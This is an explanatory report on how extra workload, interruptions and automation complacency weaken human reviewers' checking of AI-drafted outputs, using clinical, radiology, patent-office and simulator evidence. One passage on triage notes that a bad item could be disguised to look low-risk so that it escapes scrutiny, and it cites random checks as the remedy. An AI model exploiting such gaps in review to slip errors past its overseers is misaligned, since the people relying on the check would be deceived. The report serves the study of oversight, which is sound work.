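# How added workload affects the thoroughness of human reviewers checking automated outputs

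## What a reviewer's core check is and how to tell when it gets worse

Many organisations let an automated system draft a document or score a case, then pay a person to check the result for mistakes before anyone acts on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned that adding a human to an automated decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). How well this safeguard works depends a good deal on what else the person has to do that day.

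Take a physician who uses an AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the visit note. The physician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Then the clinic, which wants to know how safe the drafts are, asks for a survey on each one. Did the draft include something that did not belong, leave something out, invent something or show bias? And how badly could the error have hurt the patient, on a scale from 0 to 5? A pilot in July and August 2024 used a survey of this sort. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe and rated 356 of them, or 4.7%. (The clinics may have been content with a sample, so the low figure is no proof that anyone shirked.)

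A reviewer's *core check* is the judgement the reviewer is there to make. For the physician, it is reading the draft and deciding whether it is right. The survey is an *added duty*, a task the organisation gives the reviewer on top of the core check with no matching increase in time or staff. If the clinic had cancelled two appointments a day to make room for the survey, it would be extra work but not an added duty. *Thoroughness* is how much of the relevant evidence the reviewer examines before deciding, and it shows in the time spent, the steps completed and the errors caught.

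Thoroughness is narrower than good oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the overseer's work into monitoring (noticing that something is wrong) and intervention (having the means to stop or change it). A physician who spots an invented symptom but cannot edit the note has still done the core check well.

Suppose more errors reach patients' records after the survey arrives. The physician may be reading each draft less carefully. She may be reading some drafts as carefully as ever and signing the rest unread. Or she may be reading everything as before but leaving in doubtful phrases that she would have corrected a month ago. Each problem needs a different fix, and the clinic can't tell which one it has by counting the errors in the records.

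### Four kinds of added load

The simplest way to add to a reviewer's workload is to send more items. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose AI drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response, which gave staff more to review. More items also bring more errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-stakes fields, gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easy to produce. Even if the agency halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by 50%.

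An extra step on every item, like the physician's survey, adds time but no new errors to find. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, brings together simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. If the survey took one minute, it would add 20 minutes to a day of 20 patients, about as long as editing four more notes. But the step's content also matters. Omissions are hard to spot in a draft because the reader has to notice that something is missing, and a survey question about omissions might send the physician back to look for them. This kind of step could even improve the core check, unlike adding a billing code.

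A separate task done alongside the check affects it in a different way. A physician who watches an inbox for urgent test results while reading drafts may spend only a few minutes a day on the inbox, but each glance can interrupt a judgement. The effect on the check depends on how much the two tasks overlap, so counting the minutes will understate it.

Another kind of added load is a step that the organisation requires only when the reviewer objects. In the 2024 survey, for example, physicians rated severity only where they had found an error. Unlike the other loads, reviewers can avoid this one entirely by approving the item, so it most directly affects their willingness to object and may not change how they read. Saying only that workload went up explains very little, partly because real changes to a job often combine several of these loads.

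### What the usual measures fail to show

Time per item is the easiest measure to record. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates the standard objection to it with two analysts, each given an AI-drafted brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One reads the draft against the source filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst looks far better on time per item, even though that brief goes out with the two wrong figures still in it.

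Time spent is still some evidence of thoroughness. Colonoscopy, where a doctor inspects the bowel wall while withdrawing a camera, is a well-measured case of human inspection. The review *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* reports that each additional minute of withdrawal is associated with a 3.6% increase in the rate at which doctors find adenomas, the growths that can turn into cancer. But withdrawal time predicts detection only loosely. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* reports an area under the curve of 0.701, which means that a randomly chosen examination that found an adenoma was longer than a randomly chosen one that did not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

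Counting the steps a reviewer completes measures the work more directly. Lijo ran a small experiment in which an AI model reviewed briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told the model that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The drop in figures checked made the problem visible immediately. Such counts are less reliable for people, because a log can record that someone opened a file or ticked a box, but not whether they read the file or thought about the box.

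Written comments show that a reviewer looked at something, but leave open what. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared human and AI reviewers of the instruction files that software projects write for their AI coding agents. Formatting took up 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments and 2.8% of the humans', while missing content took up 5.4% and 24.6% respectively. Two reviewers who each write ten comments may therefore have done very different checks. A *silent approval*, an approval without any written comment, is even harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have read carefully for an hour or not at all.

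Edits are also an unreliable sign of a thorough check. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* outlines a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. But 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with the errors, so a fair number edited a faulty draft and sent it with the error still in it.

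The share of items reviewed measures only coverage. The 356 rated notes in the scribe pilot don't show how carefully the physicians read the other 7,189. If physicians chose which notes to rate, the rated ones may also have been unusual, perhaps the worst drafts or the quickest to deal with.

The remaining measure is the *miss rate*, the share of real errors that the reviewer doesn't notice. It comes nearest to what most people mean by a bad check. Measuring it requires knowing where the real errors are. In ordinary work nobody knows this, so researchers plant known faults, or *seeded errors*, among real items. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives a catch rate of about a quarter to a third in the Biro study, for both omissions and plain factual errors. Each physician had four faulty drafts, so one lucky catch changes an individual's miss rate by 25 percentage points.

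A rising miss rate can also be harmless. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error grows quickly at first, then more slowly. In his example, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and causes 600 minutes of trouble if it gets out. A reviewer who knows the true error rate should then check each draft for about 12 minutes when 10% of drafts are faulty, and for under a minute when 1% are. The miss rate rises from about 8.5% to about 85%, but roughly eight or nine of every thousand drafts get out with an error in both cases, because far fewer drafts are faulty in the second. The model assumes an ideally rational reviewer, but it is a reason to find out how the outputs have changed before treating shorter checks or a higher miss rate as neglect.

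### Sensitivity and the objection threshold

Managers often watch the objection rate, the share of items that reviewers send back. A falling rate can mean better outputs or worse checking. At the New York health system, staff went from using 12% of the drafts to using 20% after the system refined the prompts behind them, so the increase may reflect better drafts.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, can separate these possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who look for errors in AI outputs. In this theory, every item gives the reviewer a weak or strong impression that something is wrong. Faulty items give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, so some correct items look suspicious and some faulty ones look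 fine. *Sensitivity* is how far apart the two groups are for a given reviewer, and the *objection threshold* is how strong the impression must be before the reviewer objects.

Two observed rates are enough to estimate sensitivity. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags (the miss rate is whatever remains), and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags wrongly. The measure, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is

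d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound items has a d' of about 2.56. The table follows this reviewer through three possible changes.

| Situation | Errors caught | Sound items flagged | d' | Objections per 1,000 items | Errors missed per 1,000 items |
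|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 10% of items faulty | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 180 | 10 |
| Higher threshold, 10% faulty | 80% | 4% | 2.59 | 116 | 20 |
| Lower sensitivity, 10% faulty | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 170 | 20 |
| Same reviewer, only 2% faulty | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 116 | 2 |

When the rates move to 80% and 4%, d' hardly changes because the reviewer still tells good outputs from bad as well as before, but wants stronger evidence before objecting. At 80% and 10%, the checking is worse. The miss rate doubles in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The objection rate is misleading because it drops steeply when only the threshold has moved and barely changes when the reviewer has become worse at spotting errors. The 116 objections in the first case could also come from an unchanged reviewer checking better outputs.

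The measure of the threshold is c, which *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* calculates as minus one half of the sum of z(hit rate) and z(false-alarm rate). At the starting point c is 0, and with the higher threshold it is about 0.45. It also rises to 0.22 when sensitivity falls, even though the reviewer flags as many sound items as before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two groups and that midpoint has moved. It is therefore safer to look at c together with the two rates.

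Percent correct is not a substitute for d'. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) compares one person with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% with another at 98% and 50%. The first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, yet both have a d' of 2.0. Wixted also insists that a test must include both kinds of items, which here means items with seeded errors and sound ones. A reviewer who objects to everything catches every seeded error, and only their responses to the sound items show that they aren't telling the two apart.

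The distinction between threshold and sensitivity matters because the remedies differ. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, attribute this mostly to a change of threshold. Managers have found remedies for this that would fail if the cause were a drop in sensitivity. A higher threshold is also not always a fault. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows, in a model of people taking AI advice, that accepting more of it improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when the person is more accurate.

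d' assumes that the impressions of sound and faulty items both follow normal curves with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread particularly doubtful. It is undefined when a reviewer catches every error or flags no sound item, which happens easily in small tests. It is also noisy. With 100 faulty and 900 sound items before the change and as many after it, the drop from 2.56 to 2.12 has a standard error of about 0.24, so even a decline that looks clear is just inside the usual 95% margin for chance. For some faults, people must also first agree on what counts as one. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how well reviewers detect unfairness without choosing a standard of fairness.

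### Why causes are hard to establish

Even if a clinic does all this properly and finds that d' fell in its busiest months, it has not shown that the workload caused the drop. Busy months bring different patients and perhaps harder notes. Suppose physicians catch 90% of errors in routine notes and 50% in complicated ones. If complicated notes account for a fifth of the errors in a quiet month and half in a busy one, the overall catch rate falls from 82% to 70% without any physician reading less carefully. This is an example of *confounding*, in which something else that affects the result changes along with the workload.

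In the colonoscopy data, doctors found more adenomas when they withdrew the scope more slowly, but at any given withdrawal time they also found more in older patients and in men. If a clinic's patients get younger, its detection rate will therefore fall even if its doctors are just as thorough. Differences between doctors are harder to see. NEJM Clinician asked whether longer withdrawal itself improves detection or whether more thorough doctors simply take longer. A busy clinic may also bring in temporary physicians or move experienced ones to urgent work, so its average detection rate can change because different doctors are doing the examinations.

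An added duty brings two further complications. Organisations often introduce a new form because errors have been rising, in which case the decline in checking came before the form. The form may also change what people record. Before a clinic asks physicians to report errors in AI drafts, it has little record of the errors they caught and fixed, so reported errors would rise suddenly once the form was introduced, even if physicians read the drafts exactly as before.

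## How an added duty shortens the time spent on each item

An added duty weakens a check most directly by taking time away from it. For example, if a reviewer has 420 minutes a day for 60 items, each item gets 7 minutes. If the organisation then requires a 2-minute form for every item and the reviewer still has to clear all 60, 5 minutes are left for each check.

How much harm this does depends on how quickly errors turn up. Suppose that after r minutes of checking the miss rate is

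p(r) = 0.05 + 0.95e^(−0.4r)

A reviewer who spends no time checking misses every error, and 5% of errors escape even with unlimited time. The reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before. Cutting checking time by 29%, from 7 minutes to 5, raises the miss rate from about 11% to about 18%, an increase of about two thirds in the number of missed errors.

This loss is still small because it comes from the end of the check, when reviewers find few errors. They catch 52% of the errors in the first two minutes of a seven-minute check and only 7% in the last two. A second 2-minute form would raise the miss rate from 18% to 34%, and a third would raise it to 69%. An organisation that added one form with little harm therefore can't assume that another of the same length will do as little.

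A reviewer can also fully check fewer items instead of shortening every check. A full check plus the form takes 9 minutes, so the reviewer has time for about 47 of the 60 items. The reviewer can leave the other 13 for later or pass them unread. The table compares the options over a month of 20 working days, assuming that 120 of the month's 1,200 items are faulty and that the reviewer doesn't fill in the form for unread items.

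| What the reviewer does | Minutes of checking per item | Items still waiting after a month | Faulty items passed in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no form to fill in | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Keeps full checks and lets the queue grow | 7 | 267 | 10 |
| Shortens every check | 5 | 0 | 21 |
| Keeps full checks on most items and passes the rest unread | 7 or 0 | 0 | 37 |

Letting the queue grow seems to produce the fewest errors, but it leaves about 27 faulty items in the backlog. Passing items unread does the most damage because those items miss the first few minutes of checking, which are the most useful. However, the table's figures are calculated as if the reviewer picks the unread items at random. A reviewer who can guess which items are safe might do better by skipping those than by rushing everything.

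### Why waiting times grow faster than the workload

Many reviewers have some spare time in their day. *Utilisation* is the share of available reviewing time that incoming work takes up. If the reviewer in the example gets 40 items a day instead of 60, the checks take 280 of the 420 minutes, and utilisation is 67%. The form raises utilisation to 86%, which still leaves enough time to do every check at its full length.

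The wait gets much longer, though, because items arrive irregularly and a reviewer with little slack takes a long time to catch up after a busy spell. In the standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the average wait is the average handling time multiplied by a factor for how much handling times vary and by a congestion factor, u/(1 − u), where u is utilisation. The congestion factor is 4 at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. At 100% the formula no longer applies, because the queue never reaches a stable average length.

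For the reviewer with 40 items, the form raises the congestion factor from 2 to 6. If items arrive at random and all take equally long to handle, the average wait rises from 7 minutes to 27, though the work on each item rises only from 7 minutes to 9. A manager may see the longer queue and ask the reviewer to hurry, without connecting the delay to the form, which seemed to fit easily into the day.

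Hurrying can also create work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled a team that reviews AI drafts and has to repair the errors it misses. In one of their simulations, a task takes an average of 1 hour by hand. With an AI draft it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of the drafts later come back for repair, which brings the average to 0.85 hours. The AI-assisted team does less work per task, but a few long repairs hold up everything behind them, so its tasks wait longer than the manual team's unless both teams are fairly busy (more than about 0.76 tasks an hour).

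Shortening each check to make room for a form can take more time than it saves. In the 60-item example, cutting the check from 7 minutes to 5 lets through about one more faulty item in every 141 and saves 282 minutes over those items. If the reviewer later spends more than 282 minutes repairing that error, the shorter checks have lost time overall. If somebody else repairs it, the reviewer's own figures will include only the time saved.

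### A model of which items get less time

Bartolucci and Vivo also worked out how a sensible reviewer would ration checks when time is short. They start from a curve like the one above:

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p0 is the chance that a draft contains an error before review, and p∞ is the chance that an error remains however long the review lasts. The reviewer's skill at verification, κ (kappa), is how fast checking finds errors. The 60-item example used the same curve with p0 set to 1, because a miss rate counts only faulty items.

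Next, they let the reviewer glance at each draft before deciding how long to spend on it. Vague citations, missing calculations or an unusual request all make an error more likely. From such clues the reviewer forms an estimate, π, of the chance that the draft is wrong. The reviewer then chooses the review time r that makes this total as small as possible:

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first term is the cost of the time. θ (theta) is what an hour of review costs by delaying everything else in the queue. The second term is the expected loss from an error that survives the review, where K is the loss if one escapes. (At this step they set p∞ to zero, so enough review would catch everything.) More checking is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than the time costs. The two balance when κKπe^(−κr) equals θ, and solving for r gives the best review time:

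r = (1/κ) log(κKπ/θ)

where log is the natural logarithm. If π is below θ/(κK), the formula gives a negative time, which means that the draft isn't worth checking at all. This cut-off is the review threshold. It is separate from the objection threshold, which matters only once the reviewer has decided to check the draft.

Suppose κ is 2 per hour, K is 10 and a draft has a 40% chance of containing an error. When θ is 2, the review threshold is 0.1, and the reviewer spends about 42 minutes bringing the risk down to that level. When θ rises to 6, the threshold rises to 0.3, and the reviewer stops after about 9 minutes, when the risk is still 0.3. The miss rate for such drafts rises from 25% to 75%. A draft with a 25% chance of error gets about 27 minutes of review when θ is 2 and none when θ is 6.

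The remaining risk equals the threshold θ in both cases because the reviewer stops checking a draft once its risk falls to the level where more checking is no longer worth the time. Tripling θ therefore triples the risk left in every draft the reviewer still checks, and it also increases the number of drafts that go unchecked.

Bartolucci and Vivo define θ as the extra penalty for waiting in the queue when the average time per task rises slightly. With everything else held fixed, θ grows in proportion to 1/(1 − u)², where u is utilisation, so raising utilisation from 80% to 90% quadruples it. Their model contains no added duty, but a form that uses up a reviewer's spare time should raise θ in much the same way.

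In another example, the number of drafts stays the same but more of them look risky. Utilisation rises from 50% to 62%, and the review threshold triples from about 0.11 to 0.33, so the reviewer becomes more selective even though more drafts deserve a check.

This is a model of rational triage, and Bartolucci and Vivo used theory and simulation rather than observations of people at work. Only records of their reviews can show whether people who review AI-written code really reduce their checks in this way. The model assumes that a glance gives a fair estimate of the risk, which is doubtful when a draft is fluent but wrong. It also assumes that the reviewer takes the full loss K into account. If half of the loss falls on people the reviewer never hears from, and the reviewer ignores that half, the threshold doubles.

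Someone who wants an error to get through can also exploit triage by learning which items receive little scrutiny and making a bad item look like one of them. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore suggest making some checks random.

### Radiologists reading at double speed

In 2015, Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of a shorter check by having five radiologists read scans at two speeds. Radiology Monthly's *Significant Number Of Misses and Mistakes May Occur When Radiologists Increase Reporting* (2015) describes the design. The researchers selected 53 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis and sorted them into four levels of complexity. Each radiologist reported on a random set of 12 scans at normal speed and a separate set of 12 about twice as fast.

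The five radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (about 27%) at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when hurried.

This was a small pilot study, so the exact size of the increase deserves little weight. The p-value of 0.032 comes from a test that treats the 120 reports as independent, though only five people wrote them. The radiologists also read different scans at the two speeds, so some may have had harder ones in the fast session. In an interview, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several centres, with a mix of cases closer to an ordinary workload. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports Muroff and Berlin's criticism that many other articles on speed and accuracy also rely on a few radiologists reading a limited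 number of scans.

Counting misses also doesn't show whether the hurried radiologists saw less or demanded stronger evidence before reporting a problem. In an experiment by Edwards and colleagues, fourteen radiologists reported on three batches of 30 images, each at a different speed. They made fewer false-positive reports under time pressure, which hints that demanding stronger evidence may play a part. Nearly all of them managed to report in half their usual time, but they said they couldn't have kept up that pace.

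Records of everyday work are larger but harder to interpret. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* describes a comparison of neuroradiology shifts, in which radiologists read an average of 46.6 exams on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. However, reading more exams gives a radiologist more chances to make an error, even if they read every exam equally well. If errors are rare and the number of exams per shift has a standard deviation of about 21, a constant error rate per exam would produce the whole gap.

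In the same data, shifts with perceptual errors, where the radiologist failed to see something, averaged 49.5 exams, while shifts with errors of interpretation averaged 43.3. More chances to err would raise both averages equally, so the difference suggests that heavy shifts particularly affect what radiologists notice. However, busy shifts may also bring different kinds of scans, which could explain the difference.

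AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, however, found that radiologists had not spent less time on exams whose reports contained discrepancies. They had spent an average of 25.8 minutes on 27 CT exams with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on comparable exams without them. For 30 X-ray exams, the figures were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. But difficult scans take longer to read and are also easier to get wrong, which could hide any harm from rushing. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a quick report is careless, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if the same radiologist had half as long for the same scan.

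### Patent examiners who lose hours on promotion

Patent examiners provide a much larger test. After a promotion, they have less time to make the same judgement about each application, which is similar to the effect of an added duty. However, the applications they check are written by people, not produced automatically.

The US Patent Office sets the hours for each application by technical field and by the examiner's grade on the federal pay scale. In artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. In compound tools, one of the simplest fields, examiners at those grades get 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

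Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, followed individual examiners through these promotions, using data on 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Because they compared examiners with their own earlier records, natural differences in strictness between examiners can't explain the results. Supervisors also generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so examiners shouldn't get easier ones after promotion.

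Patent examiners granted 68% of applications overall. Frakes and Wasserman found that the grant rate rose by 18.6 percentage points as an examiner moved from GS-7 to GS-14, or by 10.3 points after accounting for years of experience. They estimate that the patent office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours as a GS-7 examiner.

Patent law helps explain why examiners with less time approve more applications. An examiner who can't state a reason to refuse an application has to grant it, and some reasons take longer to establish than others. To reject an invention as obvious, the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents and show that a skilled person would have combined them. After promotion, such rejections fell by 5 percentage points as a share of the total, from an average of 45%. Examiners also supplied a smaller share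 of the earlier documents cited in the patents they granted, which is a rough sign that they searched less.

The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Among US-patented inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, an average of 44% succeeded at both foreign offices, but those approved by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to do so than those approved by GS-7 examiners. The foreign offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application, so their decisions are a reasonable, though imperfect, guide to what a longer check would have found.

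Frakes and Wasserman consider several other changes that come with promotion. Senior examiners get more freedom to sign off their own decisions, so they may take less care because their work is checked less. However, grant rates also rose at earlier promotions that brought no formal change in supervision. Reduced care also doesn't clearly explain why examiners would mainly cut back on the most time-consuming kind of rejection. Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors may informally relax at the lower grades, in which case weaker supervision could help explain the earlier increases too.

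Growing lenient with age is a less likely explanation for the higher grant rates. An earlier study by Lemley and Sampat found that more experienced examiners grant more patents. But when Frakes and Wasserman separated years of service from promotions, they found that the grant rate jumped at each promotion, then tended to fall while the examiner stayed in that grade. By examiners' ninth year at GS-14, their grant rate was over 5 percentage points lower than when they reached the grade. They may have gradually learned to do the job in the shorter time. If so, measurements taken soon after a cut in time could overstate the lasting damage.

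A more basic limitation is that the study used the hours the office allowed, not the hours examiners worked. Some examiners may have made up the lost time in the evening, in which case a real cut in checking time would have a larger effect than the study suggests.

Some criticism of Frakes and Wasserman's work concerns the remedy. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) includes the objection that it is irrational to expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000. This objection is about how much examination is worth buying and does not dispute the link between hours and grants. Frakes and Wasserman have since studied the same question in pharmaceutical patents, but this is not an independent replication because the researchers are the same.

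### Staff who speed up under load

People often work faster when they are busy, and some of the time they save was probably of little use. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, measured this speedup at a large US teaching hospital. They first looked at 17,000 trips by the porters who move patients between departments. When the porters' load rose by 20%, their trips became about 3% quicker. Nobody had recorded the porters' mistakes, such as taking a patient to the wrong place, so the quicker trips may have come with more errors.

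Kc and Terwiesch measured harm in their other group, 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients. A 10% increase in load shortened the average stay by about 20%, or more than two days, and had no statistically significant effect on deaths in hospital. That result offers limited reassurance because the standard error was nearly as large as the estimate. Patients who left early were slightly more likely to die within 30 days of going home, but Kc and Terwiesch estimated the effect at fewer than one extra death per 1,000 cases.

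But porters slowed down once unusually heavy work had lasted about four hours. On the surgical unit, a week in which load ran one percentage point above average made the next patients' stays about 2% longer. A week ten points above average raised the estimated risk of death in hospital by about 2.2 percentage points, from an average of 6.8%. This last estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that a busy week can have quite different effects from a busy afternoon.

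*Past the Point of Speeding Up* describes a similar limit across a group of hospitals. As wards filled up, patients' stays first got longer, then shorter, then longer again. Staff could compensate for a high workload by working harder, but only up to a point, after which adding patients slowed care down.

In *When Does the Devil Make Work?* (2014), Tan and Netessine studied waiting staff at a restaurant chain. When staff had few tables, adding more led them to put more effort into sales and work somewhat more slowly. Past a certain workload, they served people faster and sold less. This is a reason to doubt that reviewers always check best when they have the least to do. But a restaurant records its sales, whereas an organisation may never find out about an error that a reviewer missed, so a reviewer under pressure could easily give up the part of the work that nobody measures.

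Reviewers might rush the added duty itself. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, found that overworked doctors in a hospital trauma department brought in less revenue per patient, and attributed this to less diligent paperwork. A reviewer could likewise rush the form to keep more time for the check. In the 60-item example, filling in the form within 30 seconds would leave 6.5 minutes for each check and a miss rate of about 12%, barely worse than before. The organisation would then have 60 forms a day filled in with very little thought.

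## What a second task does to attention during the check

A second task can weaken a check even when the reviewer has enough time for both. Suppose an operator watches a gauge that shows each fault for ten seconds before returning to normal. If she glances at it every ten seconds, she catches every fault, and half-second glances take up only 5% of her time. If another job draws her attention and she glances only every 30 seconds, she catches about a third of the faults, even though she has time to look more often.

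A mistake in a written draft stays on the page, but many mistakes only show up when the reader connects two details. A physician who reads in a draft note that a patient has weak kidneys has to remember it when she reaches a drug dose three paragraphs later. If she stops in between to answer a message, she may resume at the dose and never make the connection. The time and details people lose when they switch tasks are called *switching costs*.

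The machine's reliability also affects attention. *Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of an automated system that usually works. A reviewer with two things to watch has to choose where to look, and can easily neglect the one that rarely goes wrong.

### The flight-simulator experiments

The classic evidence for automation complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people performed a simple flight simulation on a personal computer over four half-hour sessions. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes an experiment of the same design in more detail.

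In the 1992 report, 24 adults did three tasks side by side on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, moved fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for pointers that strayed out of range. A computer dealt with most of the gauge faults. When it missed one, participants needed to press a key within ten seconds, before the fault corrected itself.

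Each ten-minute block contained 16 gauge faults. For some participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The researchers told everyone to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, people with the variable computer were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant computer still caught few of them. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the variable group.

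The groups did about equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the variable group didn't get this result by neglecting its other work. Practice at spotting misses doesn't explain it either. Before the shutdown, the computer missed 45 faults for each person in the variable group and 70 for each person who had the less reliable constant computer, yet the people with the constant computer still did badly. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people who work with a machine whose reliability doesn't change form an opinion of it early and stop revising it.

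In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was watching the gauges caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. People who did all three tasks by hand also detected gauge faults at a high rate, so the other tasks alone did not cause the problem. Detection suffered when people had both other work to do and a computer whose reliability stayed constant. A physician who has always coped with a busy inbox may therefore start to miss things once an AI scribe writes her notes, and a test in which she only checks notes might not reveal the problem.

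In these experiments, participants may have neglected the gauges partly because the researchers had told them to focus elsewhere. A manager who tracks response times in the inbox but not errors in the notes gives much the same instruction. The 1992 report also found no difference between the two constant levels of reliability, but so few people worked at each level that it could easily have missed a moderate one. Even the better computer missed two faults every ten minutes. The researchers thought complacency could also matter with automation that is 99% reliable, but they didn't test this.

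### Experts, training and more recent evidence

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Similarly, they thought neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's wrong advice.

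Expertise doesn't make reviewers immune to complacency, though experts may be less vulnerable than novices. Simple practice is only one kind of training, and more hours with a machine that seldom fails could even make complacency worse. Regularly showing reviewers errors they missed might help.

In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) rely on the 2010 review in a proposal for submarine crews. In their example, a technician who tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons would also watch a cybersecurity display covering nearly a thousand devices. Their proposed system would estimate how busy the crew is from data such as the submarine's depth and the number of vessels around it, then hold back low-value alerts at busy times. Because this might teach the technician to accept the remaining alerts without checking them, the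 system would also force a review of some items at intervals. They present the link between these data and poorer review as a hypothesis, so their paper applies the older finding without testing it again.

A more serious challenge is that looking less at a reliable machine may be sensible. If the joystick needs constant attention and the gauges seldom do, it makes sense to look mostly at the joystick. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) models drivers in this way. The simulated driver also has a search task, and its expected driving performance falls the longer it looks away from the road, until it looks back. In one run, it alternated between looking at the road for about two seconds and looking away for two.

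People describe some of their own lapses in similar terms. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had done well so far. One participant would give a job to a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code by itself), do something else and come back only to look at the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. But a third participant said that when they were very busy, they might not realise they had stopped thinking about the output.

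The simulator results are hard to explain as sensible behaviour alone. The less reliable constant computer missed 44% of faults, compared with an average of 28% for the variable one, so it needed closer checking, yet it seems to have received less. Learning the consequences of missed errors may change the minds of reviewers who check less because they think little is at stake, but it won't help those who haven't noticed that they are checking less.

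Reviewers can also check poorly when they have no second task. Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent and no competing task. The agent's code was correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that caused no visible failure. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, and some had evidence of the defect in front of them but misread it.

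In flight-simulator experiments, people monitored very well when they had nothing else to do. But those experiments mainly tested whether people looked, rather than whether they understood what they saw. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that its pointer is out of range, while a silent defect in code may only appear after the right test. When outputs are hard to judge, a reviewer's undivided attention is necessary but may not be enough.

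### Interruptions and multitasking in hospitals

Most of the evidence on interruptions in skilled work comes from hospitals. *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2010) reports on 98 nurses in Sydney who were observed preparing and giving 4,271 medications. The observers recorded procedural failures, such as not checking the patient's identity, which are a direct sign of a less thorough check. Each interruption was associated with about 12% more of these failures and about 13% more clinical errors, such as a wrong dose. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 25.3% of administrations without an interruption and in 38.9% of those with three, and more experienced nurses had no advantage.

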